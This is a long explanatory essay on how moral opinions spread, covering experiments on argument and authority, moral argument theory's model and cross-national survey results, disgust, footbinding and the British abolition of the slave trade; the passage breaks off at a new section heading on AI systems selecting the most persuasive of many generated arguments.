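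When the experimenters announced the correct answer without explaining it, 39% of the people who had been wrong accepted it, compared with 78% when they also gave an argument. Of the 22 people who switched on authority alone, only 7 could give a complete argument for their new answer. None of the 22 mentioned that the experimenters had told them the answer.

The researchers then showed some of the faulty arguments to 35 new people who had the wrong answer. Only one ended up with both the right answer and a correct argument for it. When people were simply told that the experimenters had said the answer was right, 4 out of 28 changed their minds, and only one person passed an appeal to authority on to others.

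People may feel that a logic puzzle calls for a logical argument, even a bad one. Mercier therefore designed another pair of experiments in which people judged which of two squiggly lines was longer, a task that offers little to argue about. About 600 people in the United States and Japan judged ten pairs and, after each one, saw answers that the researchers had invented and attributed to other participants. In one version, the other participant was always right. In another, the majority of a group of seven was always right. In a third, the other participant was right whenever they were confident.

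The tenth pair misled 78% of the Americans and 87% of the Japanese. Most of them then deferred to the other person or group, except in the third version in Japan. The researchers asked them to write an argument for the next participant and offered a bonus that depended on that participant's answer. An obvious argument was that the source had a perfect record, but a majority mentioned the source at all in only one case, among Americans who had followed the group of seven (57%). Among those who had deferred, 24% of the Americans and 11% of the Japanese instead described how the lines looked, although the lines had looked different to them at first. Perhaps they wanted credit for the answer.

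Even a clear description of a source's track record was less convincing than seeing the record firsthand. In the second experiment, about 600 other people read a description of how reliable the source had been. Excluding the version based on confidence, their odds of switching were about 65% lower in the United States, and 92% lower in Japan, than those of people who had watched the source succeed. They may have doubted the description, or a record may be less convincing when someone else reports it.

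These results cast some doubt on the idea that prestige spreads views through a population. The judge's listeners may adopt his view of flogging, but if they don't tell others that it came from him, his prestige won't help it spread further. His prestige can still spread the view widely if he addresses the whole town himself.

### When nobody can prove the answer

The students in Lyon all accepted ordinary arithmetic, so anyone who followed the argument about the bat and ball had to give up the 10-cent answer. Moral arguments are easier to resist. A defender of flogging might accept the clerk's premise that it is wrong to hurt a thief more than the purposes of punishment require. When she sees that the premise counts against flogging, she could decide that thieves deserve the extra pain. Vigilance only leads her to make her beliefs consistent, and she can do that by rejecting the premise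 instead of giving up her support for flogging.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt doubts that arguments often change moral judgements, because he thinks people judge by intuition and find reasons afterwards. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of Mercier and Sperber's book *The Enigma of Reason*, discusses his story of an adult brother and sister who have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people Haidt and his colleagues interviewed condemned this and gave about nine reasons each. The interviewer rebutted every reason, but most of these people still condemned it.

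Mercier and Sperber answer that keeping a view one can't defend need not be irrational. An intuition may respond to something the person can't put into words, and people who trust an expert can reasonably expect the expert to have a reply they lack. Both points are fair, but they would also excuse someone who keeps defending flogging after running out of arguments. Mercier and Sperber add that most moral beliefs are easier to change than views about incest.

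They support this with a replication of an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget. Nine-year-olds heard about John, who opened a door and broke six cups he couldn't have known were behind it, and David, who broke one cup while trying to take some sweets. Most thought John was naughtier. But when two children who disagreed discussed it, they were five times more likely to settle on David.

The researchers could call this an improvement because adults agree about how to judge accidents. In a town where every adult accepts flogging, a child who came to accept it would also count as improving by this method. Discussion may have moved the children towards the better view or towards the view that is easier to defend, which in this case are the same.

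Adults can also change each other's minds. After a 1998 bombing killed 29 people in Omagh, Northern Ireland, researchers brought local Catholics and Protestants together to discuss education policy. The participants changed their views on several points, learned a good deal about the subject, and found each other more trustworthy and open to reason than they had expected.

### Do moral arguments change what people do?

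People can change a moral opinion without changing how they act. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethics professors behaved no better than other professors when it came to things such as giving to charity, answering students' emails, stealing library books and keeping in touch with their mothers. Philosophers are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, but they report eating it about as often.

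Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested whether teaching students about the ethics of eating meat changes what they buy. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect, while Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer expected one. The study involved 1,332 students at a Californian university. About half read and discussed an article arguing that eating meat is wrong, and received a link to an optional film with footage of factory farms. The rest studied the ethics of charitable giving. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students.

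Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), the same researchers repeated the test with changes. They found that agreement rose from 37% to 54% and that showing the film made no difference to it. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases among 113 students who took the classes, and held steady among 226 who did not. The drop may have been larger for students who saw the film. This time, students were not randomly assigned to receive the teaching, which weakens the comparison.

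The effect may not last. Jalil and colleagues, whose experiment the 2023 article summarises, taught economics students about meat's effects on the climate and health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of the students' purchases, but returned to roughly its original share by the end of the academic year.

It is also unclear whether the argument caused the change. In the first experiment, everyone who taught the meat classes was a vegetarian, and some told their students so, which may have influenced them. According to Scientific American's *Ethics Lesson May Hold outside the Classroom*, Schwitzgebel suspects that rational argument contributed least, while Cokelet and Singer think it may have mattered more. In the second experiment, some of the teachers ate meat, and opinion shifted just as much without the film, which slightly supports Cokelet and Singer's view. But no group of students read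 a bad argument against eating meat, so we can't tell whether the quality of the argument mattered.

### Better reasoners and better excuses

Skill in reasoning can also help people avoid a conclusion they dislike. In a 1970s experiment, Melvin Snyder and his colleagues asked students to choose between two films showing on separate screens. Someone was already sitting at each screen, and one of the two wore heavy metal braces. Students tended to choose whichever film let them sit away from that person. They were much less likely to avoid the person when both screens showed the same film and they could not use their taste in films as an excuse. Students apparently needed a justification for avoiding someone in braces, but a very weak one was enough.

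Mercier and Sperber's main example is Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that all men are created equal but owned nearly two hundred slaves. He had inherited a plantation and the people enslaved on it, so he did not become a slave owner because of an argument. He warned in *Notes on the State of Virginia* that emancipation would end in one race exterminating the other. He also listed supposed defects in Black people's bodies and minds, claiming both that they needed less sleep than white people and that they were especially inclined to sleep.

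Other slave owners who shared Jefferson's ideals acted differently. Benjamin Franklin freed his slaves during his lifetime, and George Washington freed his in his will. Mercier and Sperber suggest that these men could not find a good enough excuse for keeping their slaves, and that Jefferson was clever enough to invent one. Three men are too few to show this, and Washington is a weak example because he kept his slaves until he died.

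The argumentative theory says that people reasoning alone produce excuses because nobody challenges them, and that debate should expose those excuses. In Britain, abolitionists won over much of the public and Parliament partly by arguing that slavery conflicted with Christianity and British liberty. But argument can also spread excuses. Mercier and Sperber quote a description of Jefferson as the "intellectual godfather" of a racist school of American anthropology. Once he had published his reasons, even a planter who could never have thought of them could repeat them.

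## Moral arguments as a force on public opinion

Jefferson and the abolitionists both gave reasons, so the fact that people argue about an issue isn't enough to predict which side will gain support. Moral argument theory, developed by researchers based mainly at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, tries to predict whether an opinion will gain support, and how quickly, from the kinds of argument people can use for it.

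Between 1972 and 2012, the share of Americans who accepted homosexual relations rose from 11% to 42%, and opinion also became more liberal on sex before marriage and on free speech for critics of religion. But over roughly the same period, the share who called themselves liberals fell slightly, from 31% to 28%. The theory began with Strimling and Eriksson (2015), who suggested in *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion* that liberal opinions were spreading without liberal ideology because the arguments for them work on more people.

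### Which arguments reach whom

Moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped to develop, traces moral judgements to a handful of basic concerns. The Stockholm group uses six. Harm, fairness and liberty are "individualizing" foundations because they concern what happens to individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are "binding" foundations because they concern the group and its order. In surveys, most people say that individualizing concerns matter to their moral judgements, but only some give much weight to binding ones. The researchers call people moral conservatives if they give binding concerns much weight and moral liberals if they don't, although these are two ends of a scale.

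The theory assumes that an argument is more likely to change people's minds if it appeals to a concern they have. Strimling and Eriksson imagine one person who cares only about harm and another who cares about both harm and purity. The argument that banning same-sex marriage hurts people could persuade either of them, but the argument that same-sex marriage is impure could persuade only the second. These arguments can therefore move the second person toward or away from supporting same-sex marriage, but can move the first only toward supporting it.

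The theory also assumes that people can't credibly use every argument for every opinion. Supporters of gay marriage mostly appeal to fairness and liberty, while opponents mostly appeal to purity and authority. To measure this, the researchers show people general arguments, such as "we should not be cruel", and ask how well each applies to each side of an issue. An opinion's argument advantage is its average rating for harm, fairness and liberty arguments, minus the average for the opposite opinion. If these arguments averaged 0.7 for "flogging is wrong" and 0.4 for "flogging is acceptable", the first opinion would have an advantage of 0.3.

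People on opposite sides mostly agree about these ratings. In *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) calculated the advantages for 27 issues separately from liberals' and conservatives' answers, and found a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets.

### The model

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, describe a population in which a share *q* are liberals and the rest are conservatives. In each step, a person has a probability *d* of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion. If the person holds the opposite view, the argument normally has a probability *s* of changing their mind. If the person is a liberal who holds the view with the argument advantage, that probability is only (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage, between 0 and 1.

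Let *l* be the share of liberals who hold the advantaged view and *c* the share of conservatives who do. The share of the whole population is then *p* = *ql* + (1 − *q*)*c*. Writing *l′* and *c′* for the shares one step later, the model's two equations are

*l′* − *l* = *ds*[(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)]

*c′* − *c* = *ds*[(1 − *c*)*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)] = *dsq*(*l* − *c*)

In each bracket, the part before the minus sign represents people who take up the view and the part after it represents people who give it up.

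Suppose half the town is liberal, half of each group opposes flogging, *a* is 0.5 and *ds* is 0.1. In the first step, 2.5% of liberals (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5) switch to opposing flogging, and 1.25% switch the other way because the advantage halves the effect of arguments for flogging. Among conservatives, 2.5% switch in each direction, so the share opposed stays the same. In the second step, conservatives hear slightly more arguments against flogging than for it, because more liberals now oppose it, and the share of conservatives opposed starts to rise too.

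| | Liberals opposed | Conservatives opposed | Whole town opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After one step | 51.25% | 50% | 50.63% |
| After two steps | 52.45% | 50.06% | 51.26% |

Combining the two groups in proportion to their size gives a simpler equation for the whole town:

*p′* − *p* = *dsqa* × *l*(1 − *p*)

If everyone is liberal, *l* equals *p*, and this becomes the formula for content bias with *B* = *dsa*. The argument advantage therefore acts as a selection coefficient, which measures how strongly selection favours one variant over another. As with content bias, a view must already have at least one holder to spread, but it then eventually reaches the whole town if it has any argument advantage, however small.

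The simpler equation also shows that, in this model, the advantaged view grows only because liberals who hold it are harder to talk out of it. An argument for that view is no more persuasive than any other argument normally is. The whole town therefore drifts towards the opinions of the people who respond to fewer kinds of argument. If some people instead responded only to appeals to their grandparents' authority, and everyone else responded to every kind of argument, then under the same equations the town would drift towards whatever the grandparents approved of.

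According to *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, almost nobody values binding arguments more than individualizing ones, which concern harm and fairness. This may be why public opinion drifts toward the positions that harm and fairness arguments support, but people's preference for these arguments doesn't show that they are better.

### Predicting change in 94 societies

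The group first tested the theory on a large scale in 2019, using 44 years of US polls on 74 issues. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports that support from individualizing arguments explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinions changed, while binding arguments explained little. *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* (Stockholm University) reports that opinion changed quickly on gay rights but more slowly on euthanasia and bans on pornography, where both sides have powerful arguments.

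For the 2025 global test, Strimling and colleagues took 33 issues from international surveys covering 94 societies. They recruited 965 people in the United States and Greece to rate the arguments, and the ratings from the two countries agreed closely. The table shows some of the results as the factor by which the odds of agreement changed. The odds are the share of people who agree divided by the share who disagree, so a factor above 1 means that support grew.

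| Opinion | Argument advantage | Odds multiplied by, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 1.9 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 1.4 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | 1.7 |
| Parents beating their children can be justified | −0.28 | 1.15 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | 0.68 |

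In two preregistered analyses, the correlation between argument advantage and the rate of change was 0.87 across 10 issues in 50 societies and 0.54 across 15 issues in 14 societies. The second figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.83. Across all 33 issues, the correlation was 0.63, so argument advantage accounts for about 40% of the variation. Opinion also moved faster towards the advantaged side in societies with a more liberal morality, as the model predicts.

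When the researchers calculated each opinion's advantage in binding arguments instead, the correlation was −0.65. They take this as a sign that individualizing arguments in particular drive the change. But −0.65 is about as strong as 0.63, so the global figures fit another explanation equally well. People may have come to care less about authority and purity, and the opinions that depended on those concerns may have declined regardless of arguments about fairness. The 2019 result, in which binding arguments explained little, is some evidence against this explanation, at least for the United States.

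The theory failed most clearly on immigration. The raters thought individualizing arguments favoured equal rights for legal immigrants, yet support fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the theory leaves out changing circumstances. The number of migrants has grown, and people may worry about economic and social effects that the list of moral arguments doesn't cover. This is plausible, but if circumstances can outweigh arguments on immigration, they could also have caused some of the changes that the theory predicted correctly.

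People may also not have heard many of the arguments that the raters had in mind, and an argument can't give a view much of an advantage if the view's supporters seldom use it. Simonsen (2024), in *Are pro-immigrant messages ineffective?*, notes that anti-immigrant messages have usually been more effective than pro-immigrant ones. In her experiment in Denmark, pro-immigrant messages became equally effective when they used moral rhetoric.

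As with immigration, the prediction failed for parents beating their children, which became more accepted across 35 societies even though harm arguments count against it. The evidence on everyday manners is also mixed. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies and compared the answers with data from twenty years earlier. Norms had mostly become more permissive, but they had become stricter for the most inconsiderate and the most vulgar behaviour. Concern about harm could explain the stricter norms on inconsiderate behaviour, but the stricter norms on vulgarity are harder to explain if appeals to purity are losing ground.

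### Do the arguments move individuals?

Jansson and Strimling tested whether liberals and conservatives respond to arguments as the model assumes, which polls can't show. They had 375 Americans rate their agreement with nine moral positions from −100 to 100, then do so again about a week later. Before the second rating, some people read an individualizing argument for each position, some read a binding one, and the rest read nothing. For example, the individualizing argument for banning pornography was that it exploits women, and the binding argument was that it is indecent and promotes sin. The table shows the average change in agreement.

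| | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | −3.5 | −3.3 |
| Binding argument | +4.5 | −5.5 |
| Individualizing argument | +5.7 | +5.6 |

Individualizing and binding arguments both moved conservatives, but only individualizing arguments moved liberals, as the theory predicts. Earlier experiments had given mixed results. In one, liberals also responded to binding language when it supported a liberal position.

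The effects were small, as one might expect from a few sentences of argument, and nobody checked whether they lasted. The arguments may also have differed in quality. The binding argument for universal healthcare was that it would purify America of diseases spread by the uninsured. Liberals might have rejected this because it is a poor argument rather than because they are indifferent to purity.

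People may also be selective about which arguments they pass on. PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* describes a study in which liberals were less willing to share a message supporting abortion rights if it used binding rhetoric. Conservatives were about equally willing to share an anti-abortion message with or without such rhetoric. The liberals' reluctance would add to the effect in the model, because fewer binding arguments for liberal causes would circulate.

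### Prediction and common causes

Some of the group's best evidence comes from *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022), which published predictions before the next round of a large US survey came out. Their method got the direction of change right for 68% of the 60 issues in that survey. It came closer to the results than a forecast of no change, but did no better overall than extending past trends, and it explained only 13% of the variation in how much opinions changed. When the researchers left out 14 issues connected with the George Floyd protests and the attack on the US Capitol, which they hadn't planned to do, this rose to 39%, compared with 15% for past trends.

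Eriksson and colleagues call their successful forecasts "strong evidence" that argument advantage directly helps cause long-term change. The forecasts show that the researchers weren't just fitting a theory to results they already knew, but argument advantage could predict change without causing it. If the decline of religion were weakening every norm that rests on purity or authority, it would have kept doing so after the researchers published their predictions, and the forecasts could have succeeded for that reason.

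Even a strong correlation across issues can't rule out a common cause. Adding more issues wouldn't necessarily help, since one cause can affect many of them. About half of the 33 issues in the global test concern sex, marriage, abortion or gender roles, and homosexuality appears twice. A single change in how people think about sex and family life could therefore have produced much of the pattern. Growing prosperity, emotional reactions and organised movements might also have changed several of these opinions at once.

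Causation could also run the other way. People rated the arguments after decades of change in public opinion. They had heard campaigners describe gay rights as a matter of equality, and may have linked acceptance with fairness partly because acceptance was already widespread. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time.

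Other findings are harder to explain without argument. Eriksson and colleagues found that liberals who discuss politics more often hold more liberal moral opinions, especially where the argument advantage is large, while discussion makes little difference among conservatives. The model predicts this pattern, which a general rise in prosperity doesn't obviously explain. But people who discuss politics often also know more about what their own side thinks, so the liberals among them could be following other liberals.

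The order in which groups change is less informative. *Was There a Culture War?* (Baldassarri and Park) found that Democrats and Republicans have both become more progressive on many moral issues, with Democrats moving first. Liberals also move first in the model. But Baldassarri and Park suggest that such trends can arise when younger generations replace older ones, or when people follow the media, opinion leaders and friends. Republicans could catch up with Democrats in any of these ways without hearing a good argument.

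### Are the reasons any good?

Even if arguments did cause these changes, the arguments could have been bad. The story of the boy who stole apples and the clerk's argument for fines are both about harm, so a rater would count both in favour of "flogging is wrong", although the first is unsound. Argument advantage measures how well an argument's moral appeal fits an opinion, and the raters never had to check facts.

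Because harm and fairness matter to most people, moral premises based on them may still be more likely to survive scrutiny than premises that only some people accept. But most people could share a premise simply because nobody has examined it. The theory also leaves open whether liberals are right to disregard loyalty or authority, or are missing something that conservatives see.

Researchers could test whether arguments caused the change by rating arguments from newspapers and speeches that predate the shift in opinion, so that later attitudes could not have shaped the ratings. They could also compare societies by how freely people can talk, since Strimling told Nautilus that effective arguments work only if people are discussing the question. The registered analyses left out societies with severe limits on free speech. If arguments drive the change, argument advantage should predict shifts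 in opinion much less well in those societies, including those growing richer.

To show that people respond to good reasons, researchers would have to replace a good argument with a bad one, as in the example of the judge's speech. Jansson and Strimling varied the type of appeal, but researchers could instead give one group a harm argument based on accurate figures and another group a harm argument whose figures don't support its conclusion. If both were equally persuasive, and remained so after people had time to discuss them, the fit between argument and audience would fully explain their effect.

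Opinion should also change when the relevant facts do. If people oppose flogging because of the court ledgers, some of them should reconsider when new ledgers show that fined thieves steal twice as often. In the model, *a* is fixed, so the town would keep moving towards the same view whatever the new ledgers showed. This may explain the theory's worst prediction, which was about immigrants' rights. People may have changed their minds because they saw more immigrants arriving, although the surveys can't show whether they had good reason to.

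## Other forces behind moral change

Disgust, rising incomes and fear of the neighbours can also spread a moral view or keep it going, even when the arguments for it are weak.

### Disgust and table manners

Some rules may last because people are disgusted when someone breaks them. In *On the Genealogy of Norms* (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols found that sixteenth-century etiquette rules against disgusting acts were much more likely to survive than other etiquette rules of the time. A child will probably find it easier to remember not to blow her nose on the tablecloth than to remember which shoulder her napkin goes on. This is content bias, and it works even if nobody gives a reason for either rule.

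But people also find some acts disgusting because they grew up with a rule against them. Spitting at the table probably disgusts people more now than it did when etiquette manuals had to forbid it. If modern readers decide which of the old rules concern disgusting acts, they may pick the ones that survived, even if those rules survived for reasons other than disgust.

Disgust could also have preserved some rules that had good reasons behind them, since many disgusting acts spread disease. But it can also support rules that have little to do with health. *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (Buchanan and Powell) suggests that bans on pork or beef draw on people's disgust at meat, which easily goes bad, but may serve to mark who belongs to the group. *The Role of Disgust in Norms, and of Norms in Disgust Research* (Clark and Fessler, 2015) defends disgust as morally beneficial against critics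 who want to keep it out of moral and legal reasoning. Whether disgust is beneficial depends on the case, since it is a better guide to whether meat is safe to eat than to whom other people should marry.

Table manners also differ from moral norms. Nichols later extended the idea to moral norms in his book *Sentimental Rules*, but Metapsychology's review found this part less successful than the rest. If Nichols is right, people who can't bear the sound of a whip will tend to oppose flogging whether or not fines work just as well.

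### Emotional wording

Feelings may also affect which messages people pass on. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), William Brady and colleagues analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each extra word in a tweet that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate", was associated with about 20% more retweets.

Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn challenged this in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2021). They found that the moral-emotional model predicted sharing no better than a deliberately meaningless model that counted the letters X, Y and Z in a tweet. Brady and other colleagues then pooled the available studies in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025) and estimated that each moral-emotional word increased shares by about 13%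 on average.

So the correlation is probably real, but smaller than the first study found. It doesn't show that the words caused the sharing, because an event that makes people angry could lead them both to write angry words and to share more. People can also share a message without changing their minds. In the 2017 data, the tweets spread mostly among people with similar politics, who may have agreed with them already. Emotional wording could still help people keep a view they already hold.

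### Self-interest and prosperity

Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, explains the trend towards liberal values across cultures by two causes that don't require anyone to recognise a moral truth. Many people favour liberal values because they gain from them. Also, as societies grow richer, they suppress violence better and people empathise with each other more easily. Poor families in the town might oppose flogging because their own sons are the most likely to suffer it. If robbery then became rare, even shopkeepers might start to feel sorry for thieves.

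Some research on prejudice is consistent with empathy playing a role. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) cites reviews which found that contact between groups is associated with less prejudice, mainly because people become less anxious and more empathetic. Learning about the other group seems to matter less. But less prejudiced people may also seek out more contact, which could explain part of the association.

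Self-interest explains why people demand rights for themselves better than why they grant rights to others, so empathy must explain much of the latter. Empathy can itself depend partly on reasons. A shopkeeper who pities a thief has noticed that flogging hurts, which is part of the clerk's argument, and he would feel less pity if it didn't hurt. He could still miss other relevant facts, such as whether fines deter theft.

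Cofnas also doubts that each person originally chose their own moral norms, as models of cultural evolution assume. He argues that majority coalitions controlled early human bands and forced everyone to follow rules meant to promote the common good. Coalition members still had to work out which rules would do that, so on this account a few people's reasoning could affect what everyone did, even if nobody persuaded the rest.

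### Harmful rules that persist

Buchanan and Powell ask why people keep moral rules that harm them. They call such rules "surplus moral constraints", and their examples include bans on interracial marriage and on lending money at interest. They judge these rules from a broadly liberal standpoint, which some readers will reject, but their explanations of how rules survive don't depend on that standpoint.

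Some of these rules help a group stick together. The biblical ban on cooking a young goat in its mother's milk may have kept people away from a ritual of the rival Canaanite religion. Other rules may teach people to obey, as parade-ground drill does for soldiers even though it is useless in battle. Rules can also benefit a small elite while harming everyone else. Colonial rulers designed criminal justice systems to protect their own property and power, and after independence many new governments kept these systems because they now benefited from them.

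A rule can even survive when it benefits nobody. Parents in imperial China bound their daughters' feet, which crippled them, because a daughter with unbound feet would struggle to find a husband. Suppose that parents count the harm of binding as 3 and the harm of never marrying as 10. If a daughter with unbound feet can marry only into a family that has pledged to accept her, and *x* is the share of families that have pledged, then leaving her feet unbound has an expected cost of

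10(1 − *x*)

If no families have pledged, the disadvantage of leaving a daughter's feet unbound is 10, so parents choose binding even if they all think it is cruel. Once more than 70% of families have pledged, the disadvantage falls below 3 and parents no longer have reason to bind. Even a brilliant argument against footbinding would change nothing in this model unless it also led people to pledge. Reformers in China did organise pledge societies. Duelling was similar. Most people, including most duellists, recognised how destructive it was, but a man who refused to fight faced disgrace.

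The age of a rule is therefore weak evidence that it is useful. Conservatives can reply that a society's rules are so closely connected that removing one may damage the rest in ways nobody foresees. Buchanan and Powell answer that if this were so, small changes could never have improved a society, and cultural selection couldn't have produced wise traditions. This seems a good reply to the strongest version of the worry, but Buchanan and Powell accept a milder version. For example, the stigma against unmarried mothers is cruel, but it might protect women overall in a society that gives such mothers no support.

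They therefore recommend trying changes on a small scale first, as when some jurisdictions allowed same-sex marriage before others did. People could then see whether the predicted damage to marriage happened. But such trials don't show how to weigh a benefit to one group against a harm to another, so people still have to argue about that.

### The British campaign against slavery

Parliament outlawed the British slave trade in 1807 and abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Tam describes how the campaign against the trade grew. Until the 1770s, only a few clergy and members of the ruling elite opposed slavery. In 1787, campaigners including Thomas Clarkson and Granville Sharp founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. They linked local groups across the country, published testimony about the ships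 and plantations, and organised petitions. Many people also stopped buying sugar and rum.

Self-interest does not explain this well. Tam says that Parliament did not act out of national economic interest, and the people of Manchester repeatedly mobilised against a trade they profited from.

In *A Better Ape* (2022), Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell give the most developed account of moral change led by argument. They credit what they call consistency reasoning, in which people notice that they are treating similar cases differently. For example, a Briton might think that no Englishman should live under another man's arbitrary power, but that Africans are incapable of governing themselves. If he gives up his belief about Africans after reading the autobiography of Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, he has to find another difference that matters, oppose slavery too, or admit that he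 has no good reason for treating the two cases differently. In *Why Bother with Political Arguments?* (2023), Kumar and May add that moral reasoning brings progress so long as people trust and respect each other.

Rehren and Blunden think nobody knows whether this is what happened. Even if Britons became better informed and also turned against slavery, the people who learned the facts may not have been the ones who changed their minds. Those who did both may have changed their minds before they learned the facts. Or a few people may have reasoned their way to abolition and the rest followed them out of conformity or respect. The experiments that Kumar and Campbell cite don't settle the question. In them, people judged one imaginary dilemma about killing one person to save five slightly differently if they had just read another. The difference in one experiment was half a point on a seven-point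 scale, which is a much smaller change than deciding that slavery is wrong.

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks argument alone mostly fails when powerful people reason about those they dominate. According to a summary of Anderson (2015), arguments such as the Golden Rule did little to overcome the moral biases of American defenders of slavery. Tam describes another of her examples, the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who believed in universal human rights and wanted to end slavery. But he imagined that people freed all at once would form mobs and take revenge, so he concluded that emancipation should be gradual and that former masters could teach freed people how to handle freedom.

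Her remedy is contention, by which she means resistance such as protest, disobedience and rebellion. Contention creates consequences for powerful people who ignore what others are telling them. It can also show them facts they had overlooked or denied. White people who had called Black people unfit for freedom saw them free themselves and serve in wars. Enslaved people in the French Caribbean and the American South ran away, broke tools and fought back, which forced the authorities to notice how badly masters treated them.

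Tam argues that Anderson's account doesn't fit the British campaign. Most of those who signed petitions or gave up sugar were white Britons. Equiano and other Black abolitionists took part, but they were a small minority. Animal Charity Evaluators, which has studied abolition for lessons about animal advocacy, says historians don't think the threat of slave uprisings did much to end the slave trade in 1807. Opponents of abolition mentioned the threat far more than supporters did. Uprisings seem to have mattered more to the abolition of slavery itself in 1833, so Anderson's account fits that better than the end of the trade.

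Tam's own explanation is national honour. She thinks the British public already knew that slavery was wrong but supported the trade because it brought the nation wealth and glory. The abolitionists changed what people thought a good Briton should support. Sharp called slavery "a national sin", and poets addressed their readers as Britons.

Tam quotes Robert Bisset, who wrote in 1805 that in the earlier period no opponent of arbitrary power had questioned "the justice of Negro slavery". This makes it doubtful that the public already knew slavery was wrong. If Bisset was right, many Britons had moral as well as patriotic reasons to reconsider it. Tam may still be right that honour got them to act.

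### If the arguments had been worse

To find out whether the quality of the arguments mattered, we would need to compare Britain with a hypothetical Britain where the campaigners had the same numbers, leaders and patriotic poems but weaker arguments. Two parts of British history come fairly close to that comparison.

The Quakers had objected to slavery long before 1787, but they had little effect on the public because they gave religious reasons, spoke mostly to each other and had manners that few Britons shared. They did much better after they joined the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade and addressed people as fellow Britons. Slavery was just as wrong before 1787, so a good argument was not enough. But the new approach may not explain all of their later success, because the campaigners were also better organised by then and had published more evidence.

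Defenders of the slave trade also appealed to British freedom. They meant the freedom to trade and own property, while the abolitionists meant freedom from another person's arbitrary power. Patriotic language alone therefore can't explain why the abolitionists won. They may have had the better argument, but a famous court case also helped them. In 1772, the judge Lord Mansfield ruled only that James Somerset's master could not force him out of England. Tam says the public took Mansfield to have declared slavery contrary to English tradition. This misunderstanding of the law helped the campaign, much as a good argument might have.

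If Clarkson had invented his evidence about the ships, readers who trusted him would have signed the same petitions. But the planters and merchants had money, allies in Parliament and a strong motive to expose a forgery. A campaign based on false testimony would probably have collapsed, although a few exaggerations could have survived. In this case, readers had some protection because the campaign's powerful enemies could check its claims.

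The conclusion is tentative, but these comparisons suggest that the campaign probably needed both a decent case and people whom the public would listen to. The trade might have lasted longer if the case had been much worse, and it did continue while only isolated dissenters were making the same case.

### Has reason led moral change?

In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer argues that reasoning tends to widen the group whose interests people consider. Someone defending his conduct to his neighbours has to give reasons they could accept, and the same reasons usually apply to strangers. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that different cultures have converged on liberalism because people have come to recognise that it is correct.

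Singer and Huemer both have trouble explaining why abolition took so long. People in many civilisations questioned slavery, and enslaved people often fought it. But the historian Christopher Brown, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, said that no lasting movement to end slavery arose anywhere before the British one in the eighteenth century. If good arguments were enough, we would expect several such movements to have started independently. The British movement's influence could explain why none did after it succeeded, but not why none did in the thousands of years before. Footbinding is also hard for Singer and Huemer to explain, because many parents kept doing it even though they knew it was cruel.

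Anderson and Tam need to explain different findings. Moral argument theory predicted the direction of many changes in opinion from the arguments available to each side, without considering who had organised or protested. Students who took classes on the ethics of eating meat bought less of it, without being confronted by those affected. Both results have other possible explanations, but they are easier to understand if arguments themselves have some influence.

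Tam also has to explain why British ideas of honour, which had previously supported the slave trade, came to count against it. She accepts that without moral reasoning about slavery, Britons might have had no reason to rethink what honour required. Moral argument therefore has a large part in her own account, even if most people joined the campaign out of patriotism.

Anderson still agrees with Singer that people learned that slavery was wrong. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she proposes judging a moral change by the process that produced it. If people changed their minds because they corrected a bias or tried out a new way of living, we have some reason to call the change progress. Cofnas disagrees with both, since he thinks the causes of the liberal trend would have operated whether or not the trend was correct.

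Trying out a new way of living doesn't guarantee that people will learn from it, as one of Anderson's examples shows. After emancipation, food production fell and freed people refused to work long hours, so many white observers decided that they were lazy. Freed people were growing food for themselves, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. The observers needed to hear that explanation and take it seriously before they could learn anything from what they saw.

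## How selecting for persuasion weakens the link to soundness

British abolitionists wrote their pamphlets one at a time, and their opponents had time to check them. An AI system can write a hundred arguments against flogging in a few minutes, and whoever runs it can choose to publish only the one that persuades the most people. How likely that argument is to be sound depends on what besides soundness makes arguments persuasive.

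### The most persuasive of 100 arguments

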